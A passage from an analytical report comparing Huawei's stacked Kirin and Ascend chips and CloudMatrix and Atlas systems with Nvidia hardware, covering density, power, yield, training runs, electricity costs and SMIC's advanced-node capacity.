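Huawei's figure is 155 million, but the standard method, which averages two common types of cell, gives 113.4 million for the same silicon. In Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026), the consultant Wu Zihao says Huawei's figure is inflated by 35.7 percent.

| Millions of transistors per mm² of footprint | Huawei's formula | Standard formula |
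|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro (2025), one layer | 155 | 114 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro (2026), two layers | 238 | 175 |
| Huawei's plan for 2030 | 292 | 215 |
| Huawei's plan for 2031 | 400 | 295 |
| AMD MI450X (2026), two layers | – | 460 |

Huawei's current folding method can't reach its 2031 target, since two full layers of N+3 would reach at most 310 million by Huawei's formula. Ahmad and Wagner infer that Huawei expects to add a third layer, use some EUV, or use much more aggressive multi-patterning. By their calculation, AMD's 2026 MI450X, which stacks a 2nm-class die on a 3nm-class one, is more than 50% denser by footprint than Huawei's 2031 target.

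### Inside the Kirin 9050 Pro

The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor that Huawei's papers call the Kirin 2026. Huawei claims the chip is 55 percent denser than its predecessor on the same node. It also claims that, at equal performance, the AI cores use 66 percent less power, the graphics processor 58 percent less and the main processor's fast core 41 percent less (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*).

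At the launch, Huawei used an older baseline, a phone with the Kirin 9020. TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026) reports gains over that phone of 42 percent for the whole device, 24 percent for a single core and 52 percent for multiple cores. SMIC made the Kirin 9020 on an older process, so these figures include the gain from a newer process as well as the effect of stacking.

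Teardowns suggest that the chip stacks less logic than the name LogicFolding implies. The analysis firm Kurnal Insights published photographs of two dies, each measuring 11.13 by 10.84 mm. One holds the computing circuits and the other SRAM, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits. Reviewers at Geekerwan also took the chip apart, and *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) compares what they found to AMD's stacked cache.

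These findings do not contradict Huawei outright. He Tingbo said the first version is deliberately conservative and folds only selected paths. 快科技's *麒麟9050 Pro首创逻辑折叠技术* (2026) describes a design that lines up computing units on the slowest paths with the cache they use. But the Kirin is much better evidence for putting cache next to logic, which AMD already does, than for splitting logic across layers.

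The "same node" claim may also need qualifying. An online analyst quoted by IT之家 concluded from the photographs that SMIC made the computing die on N+3 and the cache die on the older N+2.

The phone itself seems to be a real advance. Bùi calls Geekerwan's results impressive, and the research firm Bernstein estimates that Huawei has cut Apple's lead in phone chips from about four years to three.

### Where the power savings come from

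Huawei's voltage figures can be used to estimate how much of the saving comes from shorter wires, because the energy per operation is roughly proportional to the capacitance the chip has to charge times the square of the voltage.

Huawei lowered the main processor core's voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. That alone multiplies the energy by (0.9/1.1)² = 0.67. The full 41 percent cut multiplies it by 0.59, so everything else contributed a factor of 0.59/0.67 = 0.88, a further saving of 12 percent.

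Lowering the AI cores' voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts would by itself cut their power by about 58 percent, because switching power scales with the square of voltage at a given clock speed. The total cut was 66 percent, so everything else reduced the remaining power by about 19 percent.

Both remainders are close to what shorter wires should save. Huawei says that moving data uses more than 80 percent of the energy in a phone chip's modules, and that typical wires in a core became 20 percent shorter. Multiplying the two gives an energy saving of about 16 percent.

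The lower voltage has different causes in the two cases. In the main processor, shorter paths probably gave the transistors more time to switch, so part of that saving also comes from stacking. The AI cores kept the same output, 29 trillion operations a second, at a 63 percent lower clock speed, so they must do 2.7 times as much work in each cycle, which normally takes more arithmetic circuits. Running more circuits slowly is an old way to save power. It also works on a flat chip with enough area, so the headline figure of 66 percent overstates what stacking achieved.

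### From 10 watts to several hundred

Stacking puts two sources of heat over the same area, and heat from the layer farther from the cooler has to pass through the other layer. Critics of Huawei's plan expected folded chips to overheat. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) argues in reply that moving data around a chip uses more energy than computing with it. If folding shortens the distance data travels, a denser chip can run cooler.

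For a phone, the measurements support her claim, though only by a small margin in the main processor. *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* (Deng, 2026) reports that power per unit area fell by 73 percent in the AI cores but by only 5.6 percent in the main processor, because the core's power fell by 41 percent while its area fell by 37.5 percent (0.59/0.625 = 0.944).

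Both results also compare the new chip with the older one at equal performance, but Huawei advertises the new core at 3.1 GHz, up from 2.75 GHz. If that speed needed the old 1.1 volts, the core would use about as much power as before in 62.5 percent of the area, so its heat per unit area would rise by nearly 60 percent. He Tingbo concedes in her first paper that "τ is a time law, not a joule law", meaning that it describes time rather than energy.

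Even before stacking, a data-centre chip produces much more heat than a phone chip. Epoch AI estimates that a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while a 7nm accelerator like Nvidia's A100 draws 400 watts on a die of about 830 square millimetres. The table compares the phone chip with one such die and with a stack of two.

| | Watts per mm² of footprint |
|---|---|
| Phone chip | 0.08 |
| 7nm accelerator, one layer | 0.48 |
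| Two layers, no power saving | 0.96 |
| Two layers, 16% saving from shorter wires | 0.81 |
| Two layers, 41% saving | 0.57 |
| Three layers, 16% saving | 1.21 |

Large chips have long stayed below about one watt per square millimetre, so two layers at 7nm look difficult but possible. A third layer would exceed that level unless Huawei also cut the voltage, and the 2031 target probably depends on a third layer or a denser process. Total heat from the package matters too. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports that packages of several kilowatts are already overwhelming conventional cooling.

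Folding may also save less energy in an accelerator than in a phone. He Tingbo says that moving data takes over 80 percent of the energy in a large AI cluster too, but much of that data travels between chips or to external memory, and folding a die does not shorten those routes. Inside the die, matrix units are regular grids in which neighbours are already close together.

Two existing data-centre chips, Bow and the MI350X, show that stacking can work at high power when one layer stays cool. Their second layers hold capacitors, cache or connections. The Kirin's stacked die also holds cache, so Huawei could probably put cache under an Ascend chip more easily than a second layer of arithmetic circuits. Caixin reports that Huawei has also applied LogicFolding to a server processor, the Kunpeng 950, with a projected density gain of 33 percent.

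### Both dies have to work

If a single defect ruins a die and defects fall at random over the wafer, the yield is

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per unit area and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes that SMIC gets a 70 percent yield on a phone die of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect density, a die of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of 12 percent.

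A stack works only if both dies do, so without testing, the stack's yield is the square of the die's yield. Testing the dies first lets the factory discard the bad ones before bonding. The table shows how many dies the factory would have to make for each working stack, ignoring bonding failures. The middle row is for dies the size of the compute dies in Huawei's Ascend 950.

| Die area | Yield of one die | Yield of an untested stack | Dies per working stack, untested | Dies per working stack, tested |
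|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 49% | 4 | 3 |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 12% | 16 | 6 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 1.6% | 129 | 16 |

A wafer holds about 65 dies of the largest size. Bonding two untested wafers of them would therefore produce, on average, one working stack.

Huawei nevertheless bonds whole wafers, according to TechSoda, and the Kirin's two dies are exactly the same size, as that method requires. TechSoda quotes the Taiwanese professor B.W. Yang, who says that machines for bonding individual dies face strict export controls, while machines for bonding wafers are easier to buy. But Epoch AI lists both kinds as uncontrolled. Even with machines that bond individual dies, folded logic would be harder to test than cache, because half of a circuit cannot run on its own.

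These figures underestimate the yields of real accelerators, which have many identical cores. A designer can include spare cores and switch off the faulty ones, and memory can have spare rows. Huawei claims that spares bring the yield of its vertical connections to nearly 100 percent, but that figure does not cover defects in the dies.

He Tingbo has also said that the Kirin 9050 Pro has a slightly better yield than its predecessor. Under Epoch AI's assumption, the cache die and the bonding would have to succeed together at least 95 percent of the time for this to be true, because the computing die shrank only from about 140 to 121 square millimetres. That rate is plausible for cache that has spare rows and is made on an older process. The analyst quoted by IT之家 suspects that the finished package has a lower yield, because Huawei puts the chip only in its most expensive phones.

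### Tools for designing in three dimensions

Chip designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to place millions of cells, route the wires between them and check that every signal arrives on time. Today's programs mostly treat a chip as flat, but full LogicFolding needs software that can assign each cell to a layer and check paths that cross between layers.

The timing of signal paths that cross between two stacked wafers is harder to predict because the wafers differ. Transistors on one may switch slightly faster than on the other, and the mismatch affects the clock signal most. Vertical connections also add resistance and capacitance, and through-silicon vias displace cells, so folding a circuit across the wafers helps only when it saves more time than the connections add. Huawei says folding yields a net saving for memory and for the slowest paths in phone chips, but that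 the result depends on the workload.

He Tingbo calls better design tools the most important investment of the next decade. Huawei has its own preliminary tools, and researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype for LogicFolding. American restrictions keep Huawei from buying the leading commercial software, which would not fully solve the problem either.

### Equal density, unequal energy and cost

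Two full layers of SMIC's N+3, a 7nm-class process, would hold about 227 million transistors per square millimetre by the standard formula. TSMC's N3P, the 3nm process Nvidia uses for Rubin, holds about 224 million in one layer. On density alone, two layers of N+3 would therefore match one layer of N3P.

The transistors in the stack would still be 7nm-class. According to TSMC's claims, a 3nm chip uses 49 percent as much power as a 7nm chip doing the same work at the same speed, so the stack would use about twice as much power as the 3nm die (1/0.49 = 2.04). Shorter wires might reduce that to 1.7 times. Lowering the voltage could save more power, but the stack would run more slowly. Epoch AI similarly expects Huawei's 2031 target to trail a flat 1.4nm chip in power efficiency, yield and cost.

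The stack also requires two wafers, compared with one for the 3nm die, and the factory has to thin, align and bond them. Huawei used twice the silicon per unit of footprint to raise density by 54 percent, so each square millimetre of silicon contributes less than before.

On cost, He Tingbo argues that newer nodes no longer make transistors cheaper, because EUV machines are so expensive. That weakens the case for newer nodes at companies that can choose which node to use. Huawei's alternative to stacking is a flat chip on the same node. Compared with that chip, stacking shortens the wires but makes each transistor more expensive.

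Stacking can therefore help with chip substitution, and with system substitution by shortening the distances between dies. A rack of Rubin packages has as many transistors as about 450 A100-size dies. Stacking those dies in pairs would reduce the number of positions in the network to about 225, but the factory would still have to make 450 good dies. Stacking does not help with national substitution, because that depends on the number of good dies produced.

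### Older logic bonded to DRAM

Memory may be a better use for the extra layer. Memory bonded to the face of the die no longer competes for space along the edge, and He Tingbo points out that the number of connections can then grow with the die's area, as its computing capacity does.

Dongfang Suanxin, a Chinese start-up founded in 2024, is pursuing this approach. *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls* (Cao, 2026) reports that the company made its first public statements in July 2026 and described its technology as "3D stacked near-memory computing" with an entirely domestic supply chain. Its head, Wei Shaojun, who is also vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, argued in late 2025 that 14nm logic bonded to 18nm DRAM could rival Nvidia's 4nm chips because fast access to memory would make up for slower transistors.

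The bandwidth side of that argument is strong. Suppose a tenth of the connections at Huawei's current pitch carried data, each at half a billion bits a second, a twentieth of the rate in Rubin's HBM4. One square millimetre would then carry

44,400 × 0.5 billion / 8 ≈ 2.8 TB/s

Eight square millimetres would match the 22 TB/s bandwidth of a whole Rubin package. The limit would then be how fast the DRAM itself can supply data.

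Capacity is a bigger problem. Judging by Ahmad and Wagner's teardown, DRAM from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, stores about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre. At that density, one layer over a full-size die would hold about 30 GB. That is about 12 times as much as SMIC's SRAM holds in the same area, but only a fifth of the memory in an Ascend 950DT. Storing DeepSeek R1's weights would take more than 20 such dies, and users' conversations would need additional memory. More layers of DRAM would add capacity, but DRAM loses its charge faster when it gets hot, and the logic die beneath it is the hottest part of the package.

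Bonded DRAM also doesn't speed up arithmetic. Generating text depends heavily on memory speed, so a 14nm chip with very fast memory could do it well for models that fit in that memory. Training and reading long prompts need far more arithmetic, so 14nm logic would be at a greater disadvantage in those tasks than Huawei's 7nm-class chips face. The design appeals to China partly because factories can make 14nm wafers without the most aggressive multi-patterning, and because it doesn't use HBM.

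### Rivals can stack too

Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in its phone chips for several more years and to bring it to AI accelerators with the Ascend 990, around 2030. Phone chips are a sensible place to learn the technique because their small dies tolerate defects better and they sell in the tens of millions.

Nvidia is likely to stack logic before Huawei does. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation to do so in 2028 on a 1.6nm-class process, with over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. Huawei's Ascend chips will still have a single layer of logic then, with about 137 million per square millimetre, so the density gap will grow from roughly two times to nearly four. Stacking two full layers made on the same Huawei process would reach about 275 million and reduce the gap to just under two times, which is the difference between the nodes.

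According to Caixin, Jensen Huang called Huawei's approach solid but said it posed no threat to TSMC, which has worked on stacking for a decade. Huang has a reason to make this claim because Nvidia depends on TSMC, but AMD's existing products support it. Other companies may adopt Huawei's version. Downing reports that Qualcomm, which designs phone chips and can buy wafers on TSMC's newer nodes, will license the patents behind LogicFolding.

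## Using more chips and more power

Huang's third premise is that China can make up for weaker chips by running more of them, because it has electricity to spare. Huawei tried this a year before he said it, with the CloudMatrix 384, which appeared in April 2025. The system joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators into one scale-up domain, which Huawei calls a supernode. Its closest rival at the time was Nvidia's Blackwell rack, the GB200 NVL72.

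### CloudMatrix 384 against the GB200 NVL72

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Kilowatts per petaFLOP/s | 1.86 | 0.81 | 2.3 |

On peak speed, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a clear case of system substitution. Each Blackwell GPU is about 3.2 times as fast as a 910C, but Huawei uses 5.3 times as many chips, so its system is faster overall. It also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of the Blackwell system, as Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. They judged Huawei a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in scale-up systems.

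Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's for each unit of 16-bit speed. The power figures for the two systems are widely quoted estimates, so the exact gap is uncertain. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's system uses 4.1 times as much power in total and 2.5 times as much per operation.

A one-gigawatt data centre would run about 1,790 CloudMatrix systems, with 687,000 accelerators and a peak of 537 exaFLOP/s. It could instead run about 6,900 Nvidia GB200 racks, with 497,000 GPUs and a peak of 1,241 exaFLOP/s. Cooling would lower both totals. To match that peak with CloudMatrix would take 2.3 gigawatts and 1.6 million Huawei 910Cs, about twice the 812,000 accelerator cards of all types that Huawei shipped in China in 2025, according to IDC.

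### A network across 16 racks

Many chips can work as one system only if data moves between them quickly. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Huawei, describe the network in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. The system has 48 servers, each with eight accelerators, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Four of the 16 racks hold nothing but a second tier of switches, divided into seven groups of 16. Each switch in a server has one link to every switch in its own group, which makes

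48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links

Data can therefore travel between any two accelerators by going up to the second tier and back down. The links leaving a server can carry as much data as the links inside it, so traffic doesn't have to wait to leave. Huawei measured less than 3 percent bandwidth loss between servers and less than a microsecond of added delay. The system has 448 switch chips, more than it has accelerators.

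Nvidia can connect the 72 GPUs in a rack with copper cables. Copper carries fast signals only a short way, so a CloudMatrix, which is spread over 16 racks, needs optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 transceivers in the system, or 18 per accelerator. Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 Hopper GPUs in 2022 but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, the transceivers and the two tiers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

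Huawei's next design gives a sense of how much power the optics use. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) explains that the Atlas 960 supernode, presented in September 2026, converts signals to light a few centimetres from the accelerator. Huawei says that 5,500 of the units that do this replace 40,000 ordinary optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The saving is about 14 watts per module replaced, or 134 watts per accelerator. For comparison, a CloudMatrix draws 1,460 watts per accelerator in total.

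Failures also become more frequent as the number of parts grows. If a transceiver lasted 100 years on average, a CloudMatrix would lose one about every five days, and a training cluster of 8,192 accelerators would lose one every six hours. A single broken link can stall a training run because all the chips have to finish each step together. Engineers therefore need software that detects faults, routes around them and restarts the work from a saved copy.

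### The gap in newer systems

The next table repeats the comparison for Huawei's Atlas 950, which entered commercial use in 2026, and its planned Atlas 960. Each column compares one of these systems with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72.

| | CloudMatrix 384 v GB200 | Atlas 950 v Vera Rubin | Atlas 960 v Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei accelerators per system | 384 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Huawei system, 8-bit petaFLOP/s | 578 | 1,020 | 8,000 |
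| Nvidia rack, 8-bit petaFLOP/s | 360 | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| Huawei chips needed to match one Nvidia chip: | | | |
| in 8-bit arithmetic | 3.3 | 17.5 | 9 |
| in 16-bit arithmetic | 3.2 | 8 | 4 |
| in memory bandwidth | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 |

The 910C's 8-bit figure is for integers. The 16-bit row assumes that the newer Ascends run at half their 8-bit speed in 16-bit calculations. The bandwidth row uses the DT versions of the newer chips.

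In 2025, Huawei's 16 racks did 1.6 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as one Nvidia rack. The Atlas 950 that Huawei took to a conference in Jinan also fills 16 racks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026), but it does about a fifth less 8-bit arithmetic than one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. In 16-bit arithmetic, it would still be 1.8 times as fast. The gap therefore depends on the number format, but in both formats Huawei needs more Ascend chips to match each Nvidia chip than it did in 2025.

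Huawei has also been slower to enlarge its supernodes than its plans suggested. ChinaTechNews reports that the Atlas 950 design can connect 8,192 chips, but Xinhua reports that a supernode could hold at most 1,024 before the Atlas 960.

The Atlas 960 should narrow the gap with Nvidia in 2027. It would equal about six Vera Rubin racks in 8-bit arithmetic and 48 in memory capacity. But Nvidia's Rubin Ultra is due the same year, and if its extra dies double the speed, one package would match 18 Ascend 960s in 8-bit arithmetic.

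The efficiency gap is probably widening too, although this is an estimate because Huawei has not announced the Atlas 960's total power. In 8-bit arithmetic, CloudMatrix used 2.4 times as much power per operation as the GB200 rack. If a Vera Rubin rack draws 200 kilowatts and an Atlas 960 draws as much per accelerator as a CloudMatrix, the gap would grow to 4.7 times. To hold it at 2.4, Huawei would have to halve the power per accelerator, and the new optics would provide less than a fifth of that saving.

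### Serving DeepSeek on CloudMatrix

Peak speeds don't show how well hundreds of chips work together. Zuo and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters (stored values), on 256 of the 384 accelerators. They converted the model to 8-bit integers, and its scores on 16 standard tests stayed close to those of DeepSeek's own service.

The table shows how fast each chip generated answers when every user received about 20 tokens a second. The Nvidia results come from DeepSeek, which used H800s (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market), and from the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models. The last column divides each result by the chip's memory bandwidth, which is 3.2 TB/s for the 910C and 3.35 TB/s for both Nvidia chips.

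| | Tokens/s per chip | Per TFLOP/s | Per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C in CloudMatrix | 1,943 | 1.29 | 607 |
| H800, average in DeepSeek's service | 1,850 | 0.93 | 552 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test run | 2,325 | 1.17 | 694 |
| H100 with SGLang | 2,172 | 1.10 | 648 |

Zuo and colleagues emphasise tokens per TFLOP/s, where Huawei comes first. That measure makes a system of many weak chips look better than it is. The speed at which a chip generates answers depends mainly on its memory speed, and the 910C has nearly as much memory bandwidth as an H100 but only three quarters of its 8-bit arithmetic speed. Dividing by arithmetic speed therefore raises the 910C's score relative to the H100's. Suppose a designer replaced each chip with two that each had half the arithmetic speed but the same memory. The system could generate up to twice as many tokens per TFLOP/s, but only because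 it had twice as much memory, and the buyer would have to pay for and power all of it.

Two of the three Nvidia results are better than Huawei's per chip or per unit of memory bandwidth, but the differences are small and the tests were not identical. Huawei's chips served 96 users each, against 128 in the two faster Nvidia tests, and both Huawei and SGLang assumed that 70 percent of the tokens the model guesses ahead would be correct. The results show that a 910C in a well-built system can serve a large model about as fast as a Hopper chip, but not that it can compete with Blackwell, which was far ahead of the H100 in SemiAnalysis's tests.

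The network seems to work as Huawei intended. A common technique hides communication delays by splitting users into two groups and calculating for one while data moves for the other. SGLang's developers reported a 35 percent gain from this technique on H100 clusters. On CloudMatrix it raised output by only 6 to 9 percent, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to the chips spending little time waiting for data even without it.

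DeepSeek now serves models on Ascend chips. On 1 December 2026, it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to do this, and said that Ascend had been proven in daily operation, according to Chu (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*.

### Training on Ascend

Training has been harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, June 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in running models but were still struggling with training.

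Huawei had trained large models of its own by then. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a 718-billion-parameter model that the company trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 percent utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. Ascend chips have a lot of arithmetic speed relative to their memory and network bandwidth, so Huawei's engineers favoured wide layers, which need more arithmetic for each byte moved. The software improvements used for this model also raised utilisation by 35 percent, in relative terms, on a smaller model described in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025).

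A utilisation of 30 percent is respectable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 percent on Nvidia's newer B300, or 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. But utilisation compares a chip only with its own peak, so a slower chip can have higher utilisation and still do less work.

#### What happens at 8,192 chips

China Telecom has trained a model of 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, with Huawei's help. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TeleChat to Xing4* how they kept the chips busy. Copies of the model share data quickly within each supernode, and only the combined corrections to the model travel over the slower links between supernodes. In a test on 1,024 chips, the model trained 14.5 percent faster with this arrangement than with a more conventional one. The team also chose a design with 45 wide layers, which trained about 10 percent faster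 than one with 60 narrower layers.

Ordinary processors prepare the data and send tasks to the accelerators, and background programs sometimes delay them. Hu and colleagues reserved separate processor cores for this work, which increased training speed by 1 to 2 percent on 512 accelerators and by 5 to 10 percent on 8,192. In a larger cluster, it is more likely that some processor is running late, and all the other chips have to wait for it. A system that needs several times as many chips for the same work runs into this problem sooner.

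#### LongCat-2.0 and its 50,000 chips

*Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) describes the largest published example, LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators, as 杨 (2026) reports in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*. Meituan did not name the chip, but its engineers modified Huawei's communication software. They also cut the daily failure rate by more than 70 percent.

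Meituan's figures allow an estimate of how much work the cluster did. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and the cluster processed a trillion tokens a day:

6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion / 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.3 exaFLOP/s

That is about 67 TFLOP/s for each of the 50,000 chips. If they were 910Cs, their utilisation was under 9 percent. At the 21 percent utilisation that the Beam developers reached, about 7,000 B300s would do the same work. True utilisation on Meituan's chips could be higher, because the company gave a trillion tokens as a minimum and may not have used every chip at once. Even so, a ratio of about seven to one is well above the ratio of peak 16-bit speeds, where a B300 is about three times as fast as a 910C.

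Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 30 trillion tokens, which took at least 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Meituan showed that a Chinese company can train a very large model on Chinese chips, but the training run used little computation by the standards of leading American laboratories.

A growing number of laboratories are also trying domestic chips for earlier stages of training (Shen, 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*). According to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team used 1,000 910Cs for post-training, the final stage of training, on DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) say DeepSeek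 plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips.

### Which work can use more chips

In the interview with Huang, Dwarkesh Patel objected that Chinese chips would have much slower memory, which often limits both training and running models. Huang answered that Huawei is a networking company and could connect many chips together, as Nvidia does. He is right about total bandwidth, since CloudMatrix has twice the memory bandwidth of a GB200 rack, but whether that is enough depends on the workload.

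**Bulk inference**, meaning large volumes of answers that nobody needs quickly, suffers least from the use of older chips. Each copy of a model needs only enough chips to hold it and serve its users at a modest speed. Separate copies don't need to exchange data, so doubling the number of copies doubles the output. Apart from the additional hardware, the main drawback is the extra electricity.

**Training** also spreads fairly well across many chips, because they can exchange much of their data while they calculate. Using weaker chips mostly makes it slower. At 21 percent utilisation, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 60 times as many as LongCat-2.0 needed, would take 22 days at the one-gigawatt GB200 site and 51 days at the CloudMatrix site. At LongCat-2.0's apparent utilisation, the CloudMatrix site would need about four months. A laboratory could accept that for one model, but it would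 have time for fewer experiments and fall behind a rival that trained several models in the same period.

**Fast inference** suffers most, as Huawei's own tests show:

| Tokens/s for each user | Users per chip | Total tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 1,943 |
| 41 | 24 | 974 |
| 67 | 8 | 538 |

Generating answers 3.3 times as fast reduced each chip's output by 72 percent, so each token required 3.6 times as much hardware. Adding chips helps only until communication between them takes up the time saved. The same trade-off applies to Nvidia's chips, but at higher speeds.

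Better networks could reduce this disadvantage. Huawei says the Atlas 950 cuts the delay at each step between chips from 2 microseconds to 0.2. But ChinaTechNews gives the overall delay as 3 microseconds at best, which would still add up over a model's many layers.

### Whether electricity is cheap enough

Huang called energy in China free and said the country has empty data centres with the power already connected. China has enough generating capacity to run the extra chips. Patel and colleagues say it has added more than 1,000 gigawatts since 2011, as much as the entire American grid has. Matching a one-gigawatt GB200 site with CloudMatrix takes an extra 1.3 gigawatts, or about a tenth of a percent of that addition.

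Electricity makes up a fairly small part of the total cost. Suppose a CloudMatrix costs $8 million and a GB200 rack costs $3 million, close to what the press reported in 2025, and both run at full power for five years.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | CloudMatrix electricity over five years | Share of hardware and electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | $1.0 million | 11% |
| 8 cents | $2.0 million | 20% |
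| 12 cents | $2.9 million | 27% |

At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a system with CloudMatrix's speed but Nvidia's efficiency would save about $1.1 million in electricity. The efficiency gap adds only about an eighth to the total cost, which a government or large company could easily accept. If the gap widened to 4.7 times, electricity would make up more of the total, but hardware would probably still cost more.

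Even with free electricity, however, Huawei's CloudMatrix would cost more than enough Nvidia GB200 racks to match its peak 16-bit speed, including the electricity to run them. Those racks would cost $5 million, plus about $850,000 for electricity. Chinese companies buy CloudMatrix largely because export controls keep them from buying Nvidia's best systems.

Huang's third premise is therefore right about power, because China has enough electricity to make up for less efficient chips. But the premise also assumes that China has enough chips, and the evidence is against that. Patel and colleagues agree with Huang about Chinese electricity but conclude that silicon limits China. Dwarkesh Patel argued that if China has idle power, every additional chip it obtains adds directly to its computing capacity, which Huang did not accept.

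Chinese developers describe the same shortage. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax founder Yan Junjie rated his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 in December 2026 and blamed limited computing power. The shortage will grow if Nvidia's chips keep improving faster than Huawei's. At 200 kilowatts a rack, one gigawatt can power 360,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. To match them in 8-bit arithmetic, Huawei would have to make 3.2 million Ascend 960s, about four times the number of accelerators it shipped in China in 2025.

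## How many older-node chips can be made

China makes ordinary chips in large numbers. SMIC could process the equivalent of 1.097 million 8-inch wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to AnySilicon. Advanced chips are made on 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so SMIC's capacity equals about 490,000 12-inch wafers a month. TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its nodes, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

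Most of SMIC's wafers become chips for products such as cars, chargers and household appliances, which don't need small transistors. The production lines for these chips cannot switch to 7nm without better lithography machines and many other new tools. Huang's fourth premise, that China can make enough older-node accelerators, therefore depends on China's capacity at 7nm and below, which is far smaller than its capacity at larger nodes.

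Estimates of that capacity differ by more than a factor of two. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei's sources, who put China's output in February 2026 at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) put SMIC alone at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and described those figures as conservative. Part of the gap may be the difference between actual output and capacity. On either estimate, advanced wafers are at most an eighth of SMIC's total.

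The Chinese government wants much more. Nikkei's sources gave a target of 100,000 wafers within one or two years, and some mentioned another 500,000 by 2030, more than SMIC's entire capacity today. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two newest 7nm-class processes to the foundry Hua Hong on the government's orders, and heise expects Hua Hong to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei is also building its own factories.

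### Making 7nm and 5nm-class chips with DUV

Without EUV machines, SMIC has to use multi-patterning for the finest layers of these chips. Ahmad and Wagner found signs that SMIC's N+3 process uses quadruple patterning for the lowest layer of wires and double patterning for the next two. TSMC's N6 has similar density, but its lowest wires are farther apart and need only double patterning.

The extra steps make alignment harder. The lowest wires on N+3 are about 22 nm wide and repeat every 32.5 nm, which leaves gaps of roughly 10 nm. Later masks have to cut and connect to those wires in exactly the right places. Dylan Patel puts the typical error between layers of an advanced chip at about 3 nm. Independent errors of equal size grow with the square root of their number, so two 3 nm errors typically combine to 4.2 nm and four combine to 6 nm, which is more than half the gap.

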